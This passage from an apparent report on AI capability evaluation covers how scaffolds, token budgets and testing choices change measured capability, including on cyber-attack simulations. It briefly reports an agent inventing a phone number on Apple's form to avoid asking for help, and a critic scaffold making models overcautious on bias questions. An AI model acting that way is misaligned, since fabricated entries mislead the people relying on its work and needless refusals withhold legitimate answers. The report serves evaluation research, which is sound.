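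In the original study, Kwa and colleagues spent the most effort on o1 and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two to three weeks of an engineer's time for each. The other models used the same scaffolding with minor changes at most. Because better elicitation can make a very large difference, they call their results "a reasonable lower bound" and say that some models may be more capable than measured.

METR also points out that more than 80% of successful attempts cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have earned for the same task. That left room to spend more, for example by picking the best of several attempts. A larger token budget alone would probably have helped less, because most models stopped improving well before they reached their token limits. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, notes that METR acknowledges the elicitation gap but doesn't measure its size, which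 would take a controlled comparison of scaffolds.

The measured horizons are a "lower bound" only in the sense that limited elicitation can make them too short. Errors in the estimated task lengths probably make the strongest models' horizons too long. METR's rough correction would lower the figure for Opus 4.6 by 25 to 40%, though METR stresses how uncertain the correction is.

### Tidy tasks and real work

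Even if a horizon is a lower bound for tasks like METR's, it can overstate what a model can do at work. METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear goals, and come with a program that scores the result. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that the tasks are contrived and that the group of people METR timed was too small and unrepresentative.

Kwa and colleagues tested part of this objection by scoring their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources, irreversible mistakes and the need to coordinate in real time. After accounting for task length, each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points. The average task scored only 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The suite therefore contains very little of the work that models should do worst on. But success rates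 rose about as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones, so the objection is stronger against the horizon itself than against the trend.

Training may widen the gap. Developers can train a model on any task that a program can score, so models get the most practice on work that resembles METR's tests. In METR's November update, the models did worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful.

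A task's measured length also depends on who is timed. On real issues from one of METR's own software projects, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the project's maintainers. The models' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. If the same ratio held for the whole suite, Opus 4.5's 4 hours 49 minutes would correspond to between 16 minutes and an hour of a maintainer's time. The ratio for the suite is probably smaller, since METR designed its tasks to need little background knowledge and the comparison covers only a few issues.

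Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. It finds that the length of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. This measure is closer to what most employers care about, but staff choose which jobs to give a model. If they give better models messier jobs, measured progress will look slower than it is.

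Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue that automatically scored tests can overestimate or underestimate ability. A capable agent may fail because it meets a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, or because the tester can't afford a long run. The researchers had an agent build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store, and allowed people to step in when necessary. The agent succeeded with one avoidable intervention, when it forgot where some login details were stored. A single success is little evidence of how often the agent would manage it.

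### What a sound ladder needs

A ladder should test the same skill from bottom to top. METR's shortest tasks are mostly single decisions, many of them multiple-choice, while the longest are research projects, and success rates jump where one collection of tasks ends and the next begins. Adding tasks from other fields would make the ladder even less consistent. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other kinds of work, including self-driving. Horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and research, partly because the models see poorly. If a ladder alternated between programming and clicking through websites, a model might fail a task because it was visual rather than because it was longer.

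The ladder also needs tasks closely spaced in length around the point where the test-taker begins to fail. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks of between one and four hours in METR's original data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed nearly 60% of its attempts at tasks of one to two hours and none at those of two to four hours, yet the fitted curve put its 50% horizon at only 59 minutes. More tasks in this range would have shown whether it really couldn't do tasks longer than two hours or had just met a few unusually hard ones.

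Scoring has to be more reliable than the success rate it measures. If 2% of tasks are broken, even a perfect model will score 98%, and a tester will conclude that it has no 99% horizon. When METR revised its suite in January 2026, it removed 15 tasks and changed 53, usually because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was wrong or the task was easy to cheat on.

The tasks on a ladder must be in order of difficulty for the model being tested as well as for people. On average, models do succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, but there are clear exceptions. The simplest issue in METR's own project asked for short comments in ten files. Maintainers needed less than five minutes for it, and the models failed all 30 attempts. Two of those models usually solved another five-minute issue, so testers should continue past the first failure. If a model fails a low rung and passes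 a higher one, human time has put those tasks in the wrong order for that model, and the low failure is weak evidence of what else it can do.

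## One model, several scaffolds

METR's time horizons do not show how much a better scaffold would have added. Starace measured the effect of scaffolds on GAIA, a set of 466 questions that require a general assistant to search the web, read files and reason in several steps. He ran five models in each of three scaffolds on 53 questions from Level 1 and 86 from the harder Level 2, with three attempts at each question. He had registered his predictions before collecting the data. Of 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished.

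The scaffolds differ in how they organise the work:

- ReAct, short for reasoning and acting, is the standard loop. The model decides what to do, calls a tool, reads the result and decides again, until it gives an answer.
- Planner-Actor-Rater gives the model three roles. The planner lists the next steps but may not use tools or answer the question. The actor follows the list, uses the tools and submits an answer. The rater judges whether the answer is right and in the requested format, and if it isn't, the planner revises the list.
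- Planner-then-executor has two phases. The model writes a detailed plan without tools, and then a fresh prompt hands it the plan to carry out. The planner never gets a second turn.

The same model plays every role within a scaffold, so a second model's knowledge can't explain any gain. These are the Level 2 scores, without runs that a software defect interrupted:

| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor | Best minus worst (points) | Same gap, with interrupted runs counted as wrong |
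|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 24% | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69% | 75% | 86% | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% | 6 | 6 |

At this level, a buyer comparing models would have picked GPT-5.5 based on the ReAct scores, Opus based on the Planner-Actor-Rater scores and Gemini based on the planner-then-executor scores. Starace compares Opus's 28 points with an earlier result by Govind Pimpale and colleagues, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 33% of a set of real software bugs with weak elicitation and 62% with strong.

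### How much of the gap is the loop

The defect came from Anthropic's web tool, which began returning an error code that Anthropic's own software didn't recognise. It ended 314 runs, all by Claude models in the two planning scaffolds. With Planner-Actor-Rater at Level 2, Opus lost 43 of its 258 runs this way. Its gap would be 14 points if all 43 had failed and 31 if all had succeeded. Leaving them out gives 28, which assumes that the lost runs would have succeeded as often as the others. That may be optimistic, since the defect occurred in runs where the software had trimmed earlier web addresses from the model's working text. This happens in long runs, which are more likely on hard questions.

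The ReAct baseline also had different tools. It used a web browser that the model steered page by page, while both planning scaffolds had a web search tool and a text editor. Comparing them with ReAct therefore tests the loop and the tools together, as Starace acknowledges. Opus's scores on the two planning scaffolds, which share the same tools, differ by only one point. Nearly all of Opus's 28 points could come from having search instead of a browser.

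The loop clearly mattered for Haiku, which scored 26 points higher with Planner-Actor-Rater than with planner-then-executor, and for Gemini, which scored 11 points lower. Both scaffolds had the same tools, so these differences are stronger evidence than the headline figure that the way work is organised changes a score. Because the two models' scores moved in opposite directions, a tester can't find the best scaffold on one model and reuse it for the rest. Starace doesn't know why Haiku did so badly with a fixed plan. One possibility is that a weaker model writes worse plans, and planner-then-executor gives it no chance to change them.

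GPT-5.5's gaps of 4 points at Level 1 and 6 at Level 2 are small enough to be due to chance. Each gap is the best of three scores minus the worst, which can't be negative, so some gap will appear even if the scaffolds are equally good. No direct comparison between two scaffolds showed a reliable difference for GPT-5.5.

### Did stronger models depend less on the scaffold?

Starace had predicted that the three flagship models, Opus, Gemini and GPT-5.5, would have smaller gaps than Sonnet and Haiku. At Level 1, with the interrupted runs left out, the Claude models fit the prediction, with gaps of 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. At Level 2, however, Opus had the largest gap in the study. Its gap was also the largest in log odds (1.4, against 1.2 for Haiku and 0.4 for GPT-5.5), so the result doesn't depend on measuring gaps in percentage points.

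The flagships still averaged a smaller gap at Level 2, 17 points compared with 24. But testers can't rely on a rule that stronger models need less elicitation unless it holds for each new model, and Opus is an exception. So Hu and Frank's finding that the gap between two question formats tends to shrink in larger models doesn't carry over to scaffolds.

Starace offers two explanations for the contrast between the levels, and his data fit both. A poor scaffold may waste more of a strong model's ability when the task is hard, or Opus may have had no room to improve at Level 1, where it scored above 80% with every scaffold.

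At Level 2, models made 22 tool calls per attempt with ReAct, nine with Planner-Actor-Rater and six with planner-then-executor. When a tool returned an error partway through, they still reached the right answer 38% of the time with ReAct, 57% with Planner-Actor-Rater and 51% with planner-then-executor. This may be because a rater can catch a bad step and a written plan can survive one, but the different tools could also explain it. The extra calls also cost money. Gemini's cheapest scaffold at Level 2, at 23 cents per correct answer, was also its most accurate.

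Starace also predicted that planning first would help most on questions with attached documents. It didn't, though the set had only 16 such questions, and some models already got all of theirs right without a plan.

The study has a single author, and nobody has published a replication. GAIA's answers for these questions are public, so models may have seen some in training. The most important limitation is that Starace switched reasoning off for every model, contrary to his registered plan, because its cost had varied unpredictably in trial runs. A model that reasons at length before acting may make a plan without being told to, in which case a planning scaffold would add less. The gaps are therefore a poor guide to how the same models behave with reasoning on. Starace's advice to try at least one alternative scaffold still holds, because even one will show a tester whether a score depends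 heavily on the first.

### Which of two scores describes the model

When a model scores differently with two harnesses, people can disagree about which score describes the model. In an invented example, a model plays unfamiliar games whose rules it must discover. It scores 60% with a standard harness that treats every company's models alike, and 95% with one that uses context-management features designed by the model's developer.

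A model's context is the text it can use when it produces its next words. In a long task, the record of earlier moves can become too long to fit in the context, or so long that the model misses the part that matters, so the software must keep some of the record and shorten or drop the rest. An agent that loses its notes on how a game works will have to discover the rules again.

The developer would probably quote the 95%. A sceptic might reply that the harness earned the extra points and the model didn't.

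The sceptic would be right to attribute the 35-point difference to the scaffold, since the model didn't change between the two tests. But the 95% is still evidence about the model. Software that only manages context doesn't supply the rules of a game, so the model still had to find them out. If the scaffold's features gave no hints about the games, the higher score is the better evidence of what the model can do under suitable conditions.

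The lower score is better for comparing models. If a rival scored 50% with the standard harness, comparing that with 95% would credit the first model with gains from its developer's features. But even a common harness can favor some models. In the GAIA study, every model had the same planner-then-executor prompts, which suited Gemini but ruined Haiku's score. Comparing two models at their best would require a harness well fitted to each, with the same limits on cost and no advance knowledge of the tasks.

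### When the scaffold changes the question

A scaffold can also change a score by altering the question before the model answers it. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave six models four sets of safety questions, first directly and then through three scaffolds, and analysed 60,112 responses. The questions test whether a model avoids social bias, avoids common misconceptions, avoids agreeing with users just to please them, and refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones.

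Direct questions produced safe answers 75.9% of the time. A ReAct loop lowered this rate by 0.8 percentage points, and so did a scaffold in which a second copy of the model criticised the first answer. Both drops are within the 2 points that Gringras had decided in advance to treat as negligible. The third scaffold, map-reduce, lowered the rate by 7.3 points.

Map-reduce splits a question into parts, sends each part to a separate model call (a worker), and combines the results in a final call. Most of the questions were multiple choice, and the splitting usually dropped the answer options. In a sample of 150 map-reduce runs, 75 of the original questions contained recognisable options, but at each worker position, at most five inputs did. The workers were therefore answering open questions, and the final call had to turn their answers into a choice.

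Gringras tested whether this mattered by putting the options back into every worker's prompt for 200 of the questions about bias and misconceptions. Claude Opus 4.6 gave 189 safe answers when asked directly, 157 through map-reduce, and 186 through map-reduce with the options restored. Three other models recovered between 40% and 66% of their losses, and Llama 4 recovered nothing. Losing the options explains much of the drop for some models but not for all. The restored prompts also told the workers to consider the options, so part of the recovery may come from that instruction.

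A separate experiment compared multiple-choice and open questions, using 220 matched questions and five models. The models resisted pleasing the user in 34% of multiple-choice answers and 53% of open ones. On bias and misconceptions, they scored about 5 points higher with open questions, but on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, they scored 9 points lower. Some of these differences may come from the scoring, since a program marked the multiple-choice answers and an AI judge marked the open ones.

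With the format fixed, adding a scaffold made almost no difference. On multiple-choice questions, models gave 772 safe or correct answers out of 1,100 both with and without it. On open questions, the counts were 837 and 843. But this scaffold gave three workers the entire question and combined their answers. Because it didn't split the question up, the result doesn't show that map-reduce would be harmless if the format stayed the same.

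The small averages also hide large effects in opposite directions. Under map-reduce, Opus 4.6 resisted pleasing the user 16.8 points less often than when asked directly, while Llama 4 resisted 18.8 points more often on the same questions. The scaffold with a critic improved answers about misconceptions by 4 points but cut accuracy from 85% to 68% on bias questions where the passage gives the answer. This drop may occur because criticism aimed at bias makes a model reluctant to name anyone, even when the passage says who did it. Gringras saw this kind of overcaution in a follow-up with stronger instructions to look for bias.

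These results are consistent with the GAIA study. A GAIA question may need a dozen web pages, so a model can hardly answer it without a working loop. The safety questions can all be answered in a single response, so there was often little for the ReAct loop to do. The model called a tool in only about a quarter of the ReAct runs for which Gringras had a record.

A GAIA score is meant to show what a model can do, so it makes sense to look for the scaffold that brings out its best. A score for bias or flattery describes what a model tends to do, and a good score under one scaffold may not hold under another. Gringras concludes that testers should check each configuration in which people will use the model. His results call for some caution because he built the study's software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. Excluding that model from the results shrinks the loss from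 map-reduce to 5.6 points.

### Obstacles that have nothing to do with the skill

Even a good scaffold won't get an agent past a security prompt that only a person may answer. Kapoor and colleagues let people help with such obstacles in their iPhone app test and recorded every intervention.

The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in an open scaffold called OpenClaw, with a virtual Mac and accounts for email, code and Apple's developer service. The researchers ran two rehearsals to find faults in the set-up. In the real attempt, the agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, fill in Apple's forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later.

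People stepped in five times, four of them unavoidably, because Apple's rules required a person or the scaffold's software had crashed. The fifth time, the agent had forgotten its login details and asked for help, then found a stored key and carried on. Kapoor and colleagues attribute this to poor memory over a long task rather than an inability to log in. They admit that blaming the crash on the software was a judgement call, and such calls determine how independent the agent looks.

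The run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost only $25, and nearly all the rest was spent checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through, without being told to, the agent handed the checks to helper agents and kept shorter notes, which cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3. A small budget could have ended the run while the agent was waiting for Apple, and a tester might have recorded that the agent couldn't publish an app.

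This success shows that the agent could take a simple app through the whole process with this scaffold, budget and amount of help. The agent's knowledge that it was in a test doesn't weaken that conclusion, because wanting to look capable isn't enough to get an app published. Even one success is a useful warning to Apple that agents may soon submit large numbers of apps, and the researchers told the company four weeks before they published.

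One successful run is weak evidence of reliability, since an agent that succeeds only once in 20 attempts still has a 5% chance of succeeding on its first. It also can't show that this model is better than another, because two attempts by the same model may differ more than two models do. Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the test didn't show whether the agent could handle a rejection.

Apple approved the app despite faults in the agent's work. The app has a sound switch that does nothing, and its picture in the App Store has visible formatting errors. According to its log, the agent also invented a phone number for Apple's form when it could have asked for a real one. The researchers had told it that they would count avoidable requests for help, which may have encouraged this. A test that recorded only whether Apple published the app would have missed all these faults.

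### Which model, and with which settings

Readers of published research often can't tell what scaffold a model had, or even whether the model was recent. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in medicine, law, education, programming and other fields. They used an AI model to extract the details and checked samples of its work.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmark results into one score. In the median paper, the best model tested scored 10.45 points lower on this index than the best model available at the time of the test. That gap is about 1.3 times the one between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

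The figure depends heavily on when the tests took place, and most papers don't report the date. Where it was missing, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed the test took place 180 days before publication. Assuming a year instead lowers the median gap to 3.83 points, because the models available then were weaker, and assuming no delay raises it to 14.84. In the 746 papers that report a date and name a model with an index score, the median gap was 3.52.

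The lower figure needs no guess about dates, but those 746 papers may not be typical. Among the full texts available to the audit, 28% of medical papers gave a test date, compared with 5% of programming papers. To check whether the two figures differ because of the 180-day rule or the choice of papers, the researchers could apply the rule to the 746 papers, ignoring their known test dates. If the gap rose to about 10 points, the rule would explain the difference. Both figures support the conclusion that the typical paper tests a model some way behind the best.

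Neither figure measures elicitation. The index gives a model the same score however a researcher used it, so a paper that tests the best available model with no tools and a careless prompt has a gap of zero, even though it underestimates what the model can do. A paper that gets everything possible out of an old model has a large gap, though it may measure that model's ability very well.

The audit's figures on undisclosed settings are more relevant to elicitation. Among papers whose main model could reason before answering, 21% of full texts and only 2% of abstracts said whether reasoning was on. Where the model could use tools, just under 6% of full texts said whether it had any. About 1% reported every setting that applied. When a paper reports a failure without saying whether the model had tools, a reader can't tell whether the model lacked the skill or a search tool. Some of these researchers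 may still have elicited their models well.

About half of the abstracts nonetheless state their conclusions about AI or language models in general. Gringras and Salahshoor found that papers with negative conclusions tested models no more outdated than those in papers with positive conclusions, contrary to their prediction. Comparing the conclusions of papers that withheld tools or reasoning with those of papers that allowed them would require details that most of the papers leave out.

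## Cyber tests, and what it takes to say that a model cannot do something

In April 2024, researchers at Meta published *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), which tested how well language models could attack software. Each test gave a model the source code of a small program with a deliberate security flaw, and the model had to supply an input that exploited the flaw. The researchers generated most of the programs at random so that no model could have memorised the answers. None of the models did well, and most scored 0 on the buffer overflow tests, which involve a common kind of memory error. The researchers concluded that language models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states".

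Two months later, two members of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws in software, published a retest. Glazunov and Brand (2024) thought that Meta had posed the problems in an unrealistically hard way. Its prompt gave the model a whole source file and demanded the answer alone, with no reasoning. A human expert would try an idea, see what the program did, and revise the idea. Glazunov and Brand therefore built a scaffold, Project Naptime, in which a model could reason at length, look through the code, do calculations, watch the program run and submit an answer for automatic checking. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps. These are the average scores on the buffer overflow tests, counting the best of the attempts at each problem:

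| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 10 attempts | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1% | 19% | 4% | 12% | 21% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2% | 20% | 71% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0% | 1% | 1% | 14% | 26% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1% | 2% | 40% | 96% | 99% |

GPT-4 Turbo's score reportedly rose from 5% to 100%. Glazunov and Brand give 5% as Meta's original result, but they got 2% when they ran Meta's prompt themselves. The model reached 100% with ten attempts per problem. With one attempt per problem, its score rose from 2% to 71%.

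Meta gave half marks for partial solutions, so the 5% is not necessarily the share of flaws the model exploited, although *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes it that way. When Google repeated Meta's prompt, every answer that scored was only a partial solution. GPT-4 Turbo's 20% after 20 attempts therefore means it partly solved 40% of the problems and fully solved none. Glazunov and Brand expected the score to level off at about 50% with further attempts, so repetition alone can't explain the perfect score. But they changed several other things at once, and their results don't show how much of the improvement came from the reasoning, the tools or the feedback.

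GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing. Naptime no longer required the model to answer in one go, but it did require the model to use several tools in the right order, which smaller models did unreliably. Smaller models also scored lower because neither prompt told them to look for a security flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence telling the model to look for one, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score after 20 attempts rose from 26% to as much as 72%.

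On a second set of tests, about other memory errors, the retest found some mistakes that raised scores and others that lowered them. GPT-4 Turbo reached 76% with Naptime after 20 attempts, but some of the programs had an easy solution that Meta hadn't intended. Removing it lowered the score to 55%. On the corrected tests, a single attempt with Meta's prompt scored 12%. Detecting success more reliably raised this to 26% without changing the model's task. About a third of the total improvement, from 12% to 55%, therefore came from better scoring.

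Glazunov and Brand thought that models needed substantial progress before they could make much difference to a security researcher's daily work, and didn't claim that the models were dangerous. Much of that work is finding the right place to look, whereas the tests used short programs that always contained a flaw. That November, Willison (2024) reported that the team's next system, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, had found an unknown flaw in the database software SQLite, in time for its developers to fix it before release. The skill was evidently not confined to short test programs. Meta's low scores were therefore poor evidence for its conclusion, though the conclusion may still have been right for the models of early 2024.

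### Partial credit for an unfinished attack

Half marks are a crude form of partial credit. The UK government's AI Security Institute uses a much finer one in "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company's network. The institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the attack's 32 steps, which run from first exploration to full control. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps over ten attempts and never finished. A pass-or-fail test would have given it zero, the same as the much older GPT-4o.

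In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten. The three complete attempts account for 96 of the roughly 220 total steps, so the other seven averaged about 18, little further than Opus 4.6 got on average. Someone who saw only the averages would have missed the most worrying change, which was that a model could now finish.

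The steps aren't equally hard, so completing 16 of 32 doesn't mean a model is halfway to finishing. Later steps also depend on earlier ones, so a model that gets stuck never reaches the rest. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which tests attacks on the systems that control industrial equipment. The institute warns that this doesn't show the model is bad at such attacks, because it got stuck earlier, in the ordinary computer network. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that a month later a newer version finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. Because the model had changed, these results don't settle what the April version could have done with the industrial part.

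Testers could have found that out by starting the April version past the obstacle or helping it over. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) provides this kind of help on 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. A model can attempt a task unguided, with only the final goal, or guided by smaller questions that lead up to it. A model that fails unguided but answers most of the smaller questions has many of the skills it needs, but lacks either a plan or one particular step.

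The smaller questions give the model part of the plan, though, so success with them shows what it could contribute to someone who already knows how to proceed. It is much weaker evidence that the model could carry out an attack alone or for a beginner.

Finishing a simulation is also limited evidence, because the institute's networks have no defenders and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. The institute says that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them, but that it doesn't know whether the model can attack well-defended ones.

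### How many tokens are enough

The AI Security Institute gave the best models it tested up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at The Last Ones. Earlier models would have wasted most of a budget that large, because they lost track of their work or couldn't recover from a mistake. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which the institute wrote with the security company Irregular, reports that this began to change in November 2025. Recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. About 8% of the institute's tasks went unsolved until it raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

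Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In the institute's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is 25 points over 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling. If the trend continued, the model would need about 660 million tokens to reach 50%.

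McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, looked for the same effect in other fields. They gave six models much larger budgets than usual, and when the working text grew too long, the software replaced the older part with a summary. The last column divides the average gain by the number of times the budget doubled:

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Gain (points) | Gain per doubling |
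|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

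The FrontierMath figure is rough because it rests on 12 problems. TerminalBench seems to gain little only because its usual budget was already close to the new limit, and all six models were still improving when they reached that limit. On HealthBench, 600 times the budget made almost no difference. A tester therefore can't know whether a larger budget will help without trying several.

The cyber tests needed the largest token budgets. On 71 hacking tasks, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues compared were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a low level and the newer version of Mythos Preview at a high one. Once a model levels off, more tokens won't help with that scaffold, but a better scaffold still might. In the buffer overflow tests, GPT-4 Turbo did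 better when it was given tools.

Newer models improved mainly by solving harder tasks and solving them more often. Their gains in token efficiency were less consistent. A fixed token budget can therefore underestimate a new model's ability more than an old one's, and comparing two generations at a small budget may make progress look slower than it is.

### "It failed our tests, so it cannot do this"

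Developers have used test results like these to argue that a model is safe to release. The argument runs from "the model failed our tests" to "nobody can do serious harm with it", and it needs at least four further claims:

- The tests are no harder than what an attacker would need the model to do.
- The testers made enough attempts to notice a rare success.
- The testers got at least as much out of the model as any attacker could.
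- All this will stay true for as long as attackers can use the model.

It also assumes that the model was trying, which a later section takes up.

A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten has about a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row. To be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 failures in a row. Even a 1% success rate may be too high, because an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts then has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. At the institute's average cost of about $10 for an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens, 100 attempts would cost about $1,000. Attackers on real networks can seldom fail this often, because a failed attempt may alert the defenders.

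Barnett and Thiergart doubt the claim about elicitation. They write that a model's success on a test gives a lower bound on its capability, but failure gives no upper bound, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether the test brought out the best the model can do. Their main example is Naptime.

Barnett and Thiergart do allow one exception in principle. If the danger is that people will misuse the model, testers only have to find everything an attacker could get it to do, rather than everything it can do. Testers may have advantages over attackers, because a developer can let them use versions without safety training or fine-tune the model for the dangerous task. These advantages disappear if attackers steal the model's parameters or the developer publishes them. Barnett and Thiergart think that in practice current tests are extremely likely to miss something important.

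Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* is more optimistic about this case. It proposes using a red team to play the attackers in the test, and asking whether the team has at least as much skill and labour as they do. A red team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers all the lone terrorists who might try to use the model, and each member is probably more skilled. If such a team fails, there is good reason to think the terrorists would too.

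Both positions allow failed tests to count when the testers are better than the attackers, but they differ over how often anyone can know this. For lone amateurs, a rough comparison of numbers and skills may be enough. Barnett and Thiergart point out that it isn't enough for a hostile state, because the state's abilities are secret. They add that a state may have little use for a model that is no better than its own experts, unless the model makes attacks much cheaper. They don't think the comparison works at all for a model acting on its own, because the model might use abilities that no human tester had found.

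Attackers can also use scaffolds and methods invented after the tests. The Redwood post proposes repeating the tests as methods improve, but this works only while the developer keeps control of the model. A developer can withdraw or restrict a model that runs on its own computers, but can't take back one that people have downloaded. For a downloadable model, the red team would have to do the work of everyone who might later improve it, and the post doubts that any team could.

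A developer can also leave a margin. In an invented example, a developer decides that a 50% success rate on certain tasks would call for stronger safeguards, and it expects attackers to later have 25 times its own token budget. In the institute's example, that much extra budget raises the success rate from 5% to 30%, a gain of 2.1 in log odds. Subtracting 2.1 from the log odds of 50% gives 11%, so the developer should add the safeguards when its own tests reach 11%.

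Barnett and Thiergart recommend limits that are conservative in this way, but nobody knows how large the margin should be. On the buffer overflow tests, a margin of 2.1 in log-odds would have raised GPT-4 Turbo's score of 2% to a worst case of 14%, but the model scored 71% in one attempt when it used Naptime.

### The case against eliciting without limit

Testers should not always spend more, because success rises with the logarithm of the budget, and each further gain of the same size costs twice as much as the one before. At the institute's limit of 50 million tokens, no single attempt cost more than $60. An attacker has to pay only for the one task that matters to them, but testing one model with one scaffold on 71 tasks, at five attempts each, takes 355 attempts, or about $3,550 at $10 per attempt. Ten times the token budget could cost ten times as much, and staff time is extra.

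Irregular suggests using the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the budget per attempt is small, because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens go mostly to attempts that have already gone wrong. Testing at the budget where the cost per success is lowest is a sensible way to find out what an attack would cost, but it isn't enough to rule out an attack, since a determined attacker may be willing to pay more.

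Strong elicitation can also give a score that no real user would match. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers to a question, and in half of the runs told them after each answer whether it was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the repeated answers added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without. The feedback is realistic for hacking tasks, because an attacker can see whether a break-in has worked, but someone who asks a model a difficult scientific question usually has no one to tell them which answer is correct.

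Even in the runs without feedback, one right answer among many counted as a success. When the researchers counted only the first or the last answer, success rates fell on most of the tests. A user who can't recognise the right answer would get a success rate closer to these lower ones.

The right amount of elicitation therefore depends on whose use of the model the test is meant to represent. McFadyen and colleagues want results for both large and small budgets, because a large budget shows what a well-funded group could achieve and a small one shows what almost anyone could. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know both. If a model can help with an attack only after experts have spent months building a scaffold, the danger is smaller and less immediate than if it can do so from a plain chat window, so the safeguards can differ.

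### What the rules ask for

In Europe, elicitation has become part of how developers comply with the law. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how companies can meet the safety and security duties that the EU's AI Act places on the most advanced models. The Code is voluntary, and companies may show compliance in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), which also says the European Commission can enforce the rules from 2 August 2026. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs who drafted the safety chapter say they had only about 5 to 15 companies in mind.

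Appendix 3.2 covers under-elicitation, which means testing a model so weakly that its score falls well below its capability. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign must use at least state-of-the-art methods that minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model. The methods must also match the abilities of potential misusers and the way the company expects people to use the model. Examples include larger computing budgets, scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and better prompts.

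The requirement to match potential misusers comes close to making the Redwood post's comparison mandatory. But a company still has to judge who those misusers are, whether its own staff are as good as them, and what counts as state of the art, which changes quickly. A limit of a few million tokens was normal for cyber tests until late 2025, and the institute's results suggest that it would now hide a good deal of a model's ability.

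The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist for the institute's own staff. Researchers must choose a proper baseline, run a pilot study first, and keep the test questions out of whatever they use to improve the model's performance. They find and fix glaring failures, check that the model has suitable tools, and try every prompting technique that might help. They also report failed elicitation attempts so that colleagues don't repeat them. The protocol suggests adjusting the effort to different kinds of attacker, who vary in technical skill, expert knowledge and computing power.

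Much of this would have caught the problems with Meta's buffer overflow tests. For example, a pilot that gave the model a few tools would have shown that the format was limiting its performance. But the institute calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and leaves the more creative side to "evolving norms" among its staff. Evaluators still have to decide whether a failure is a fault to fix or a real limit of the model, and when nothing else is worth trying. NAAIMES (2026), guidance for outside evaluators from an international network, likewise makes elicitation experiments part of designing a test, after the evaluators have decided what the test is for.

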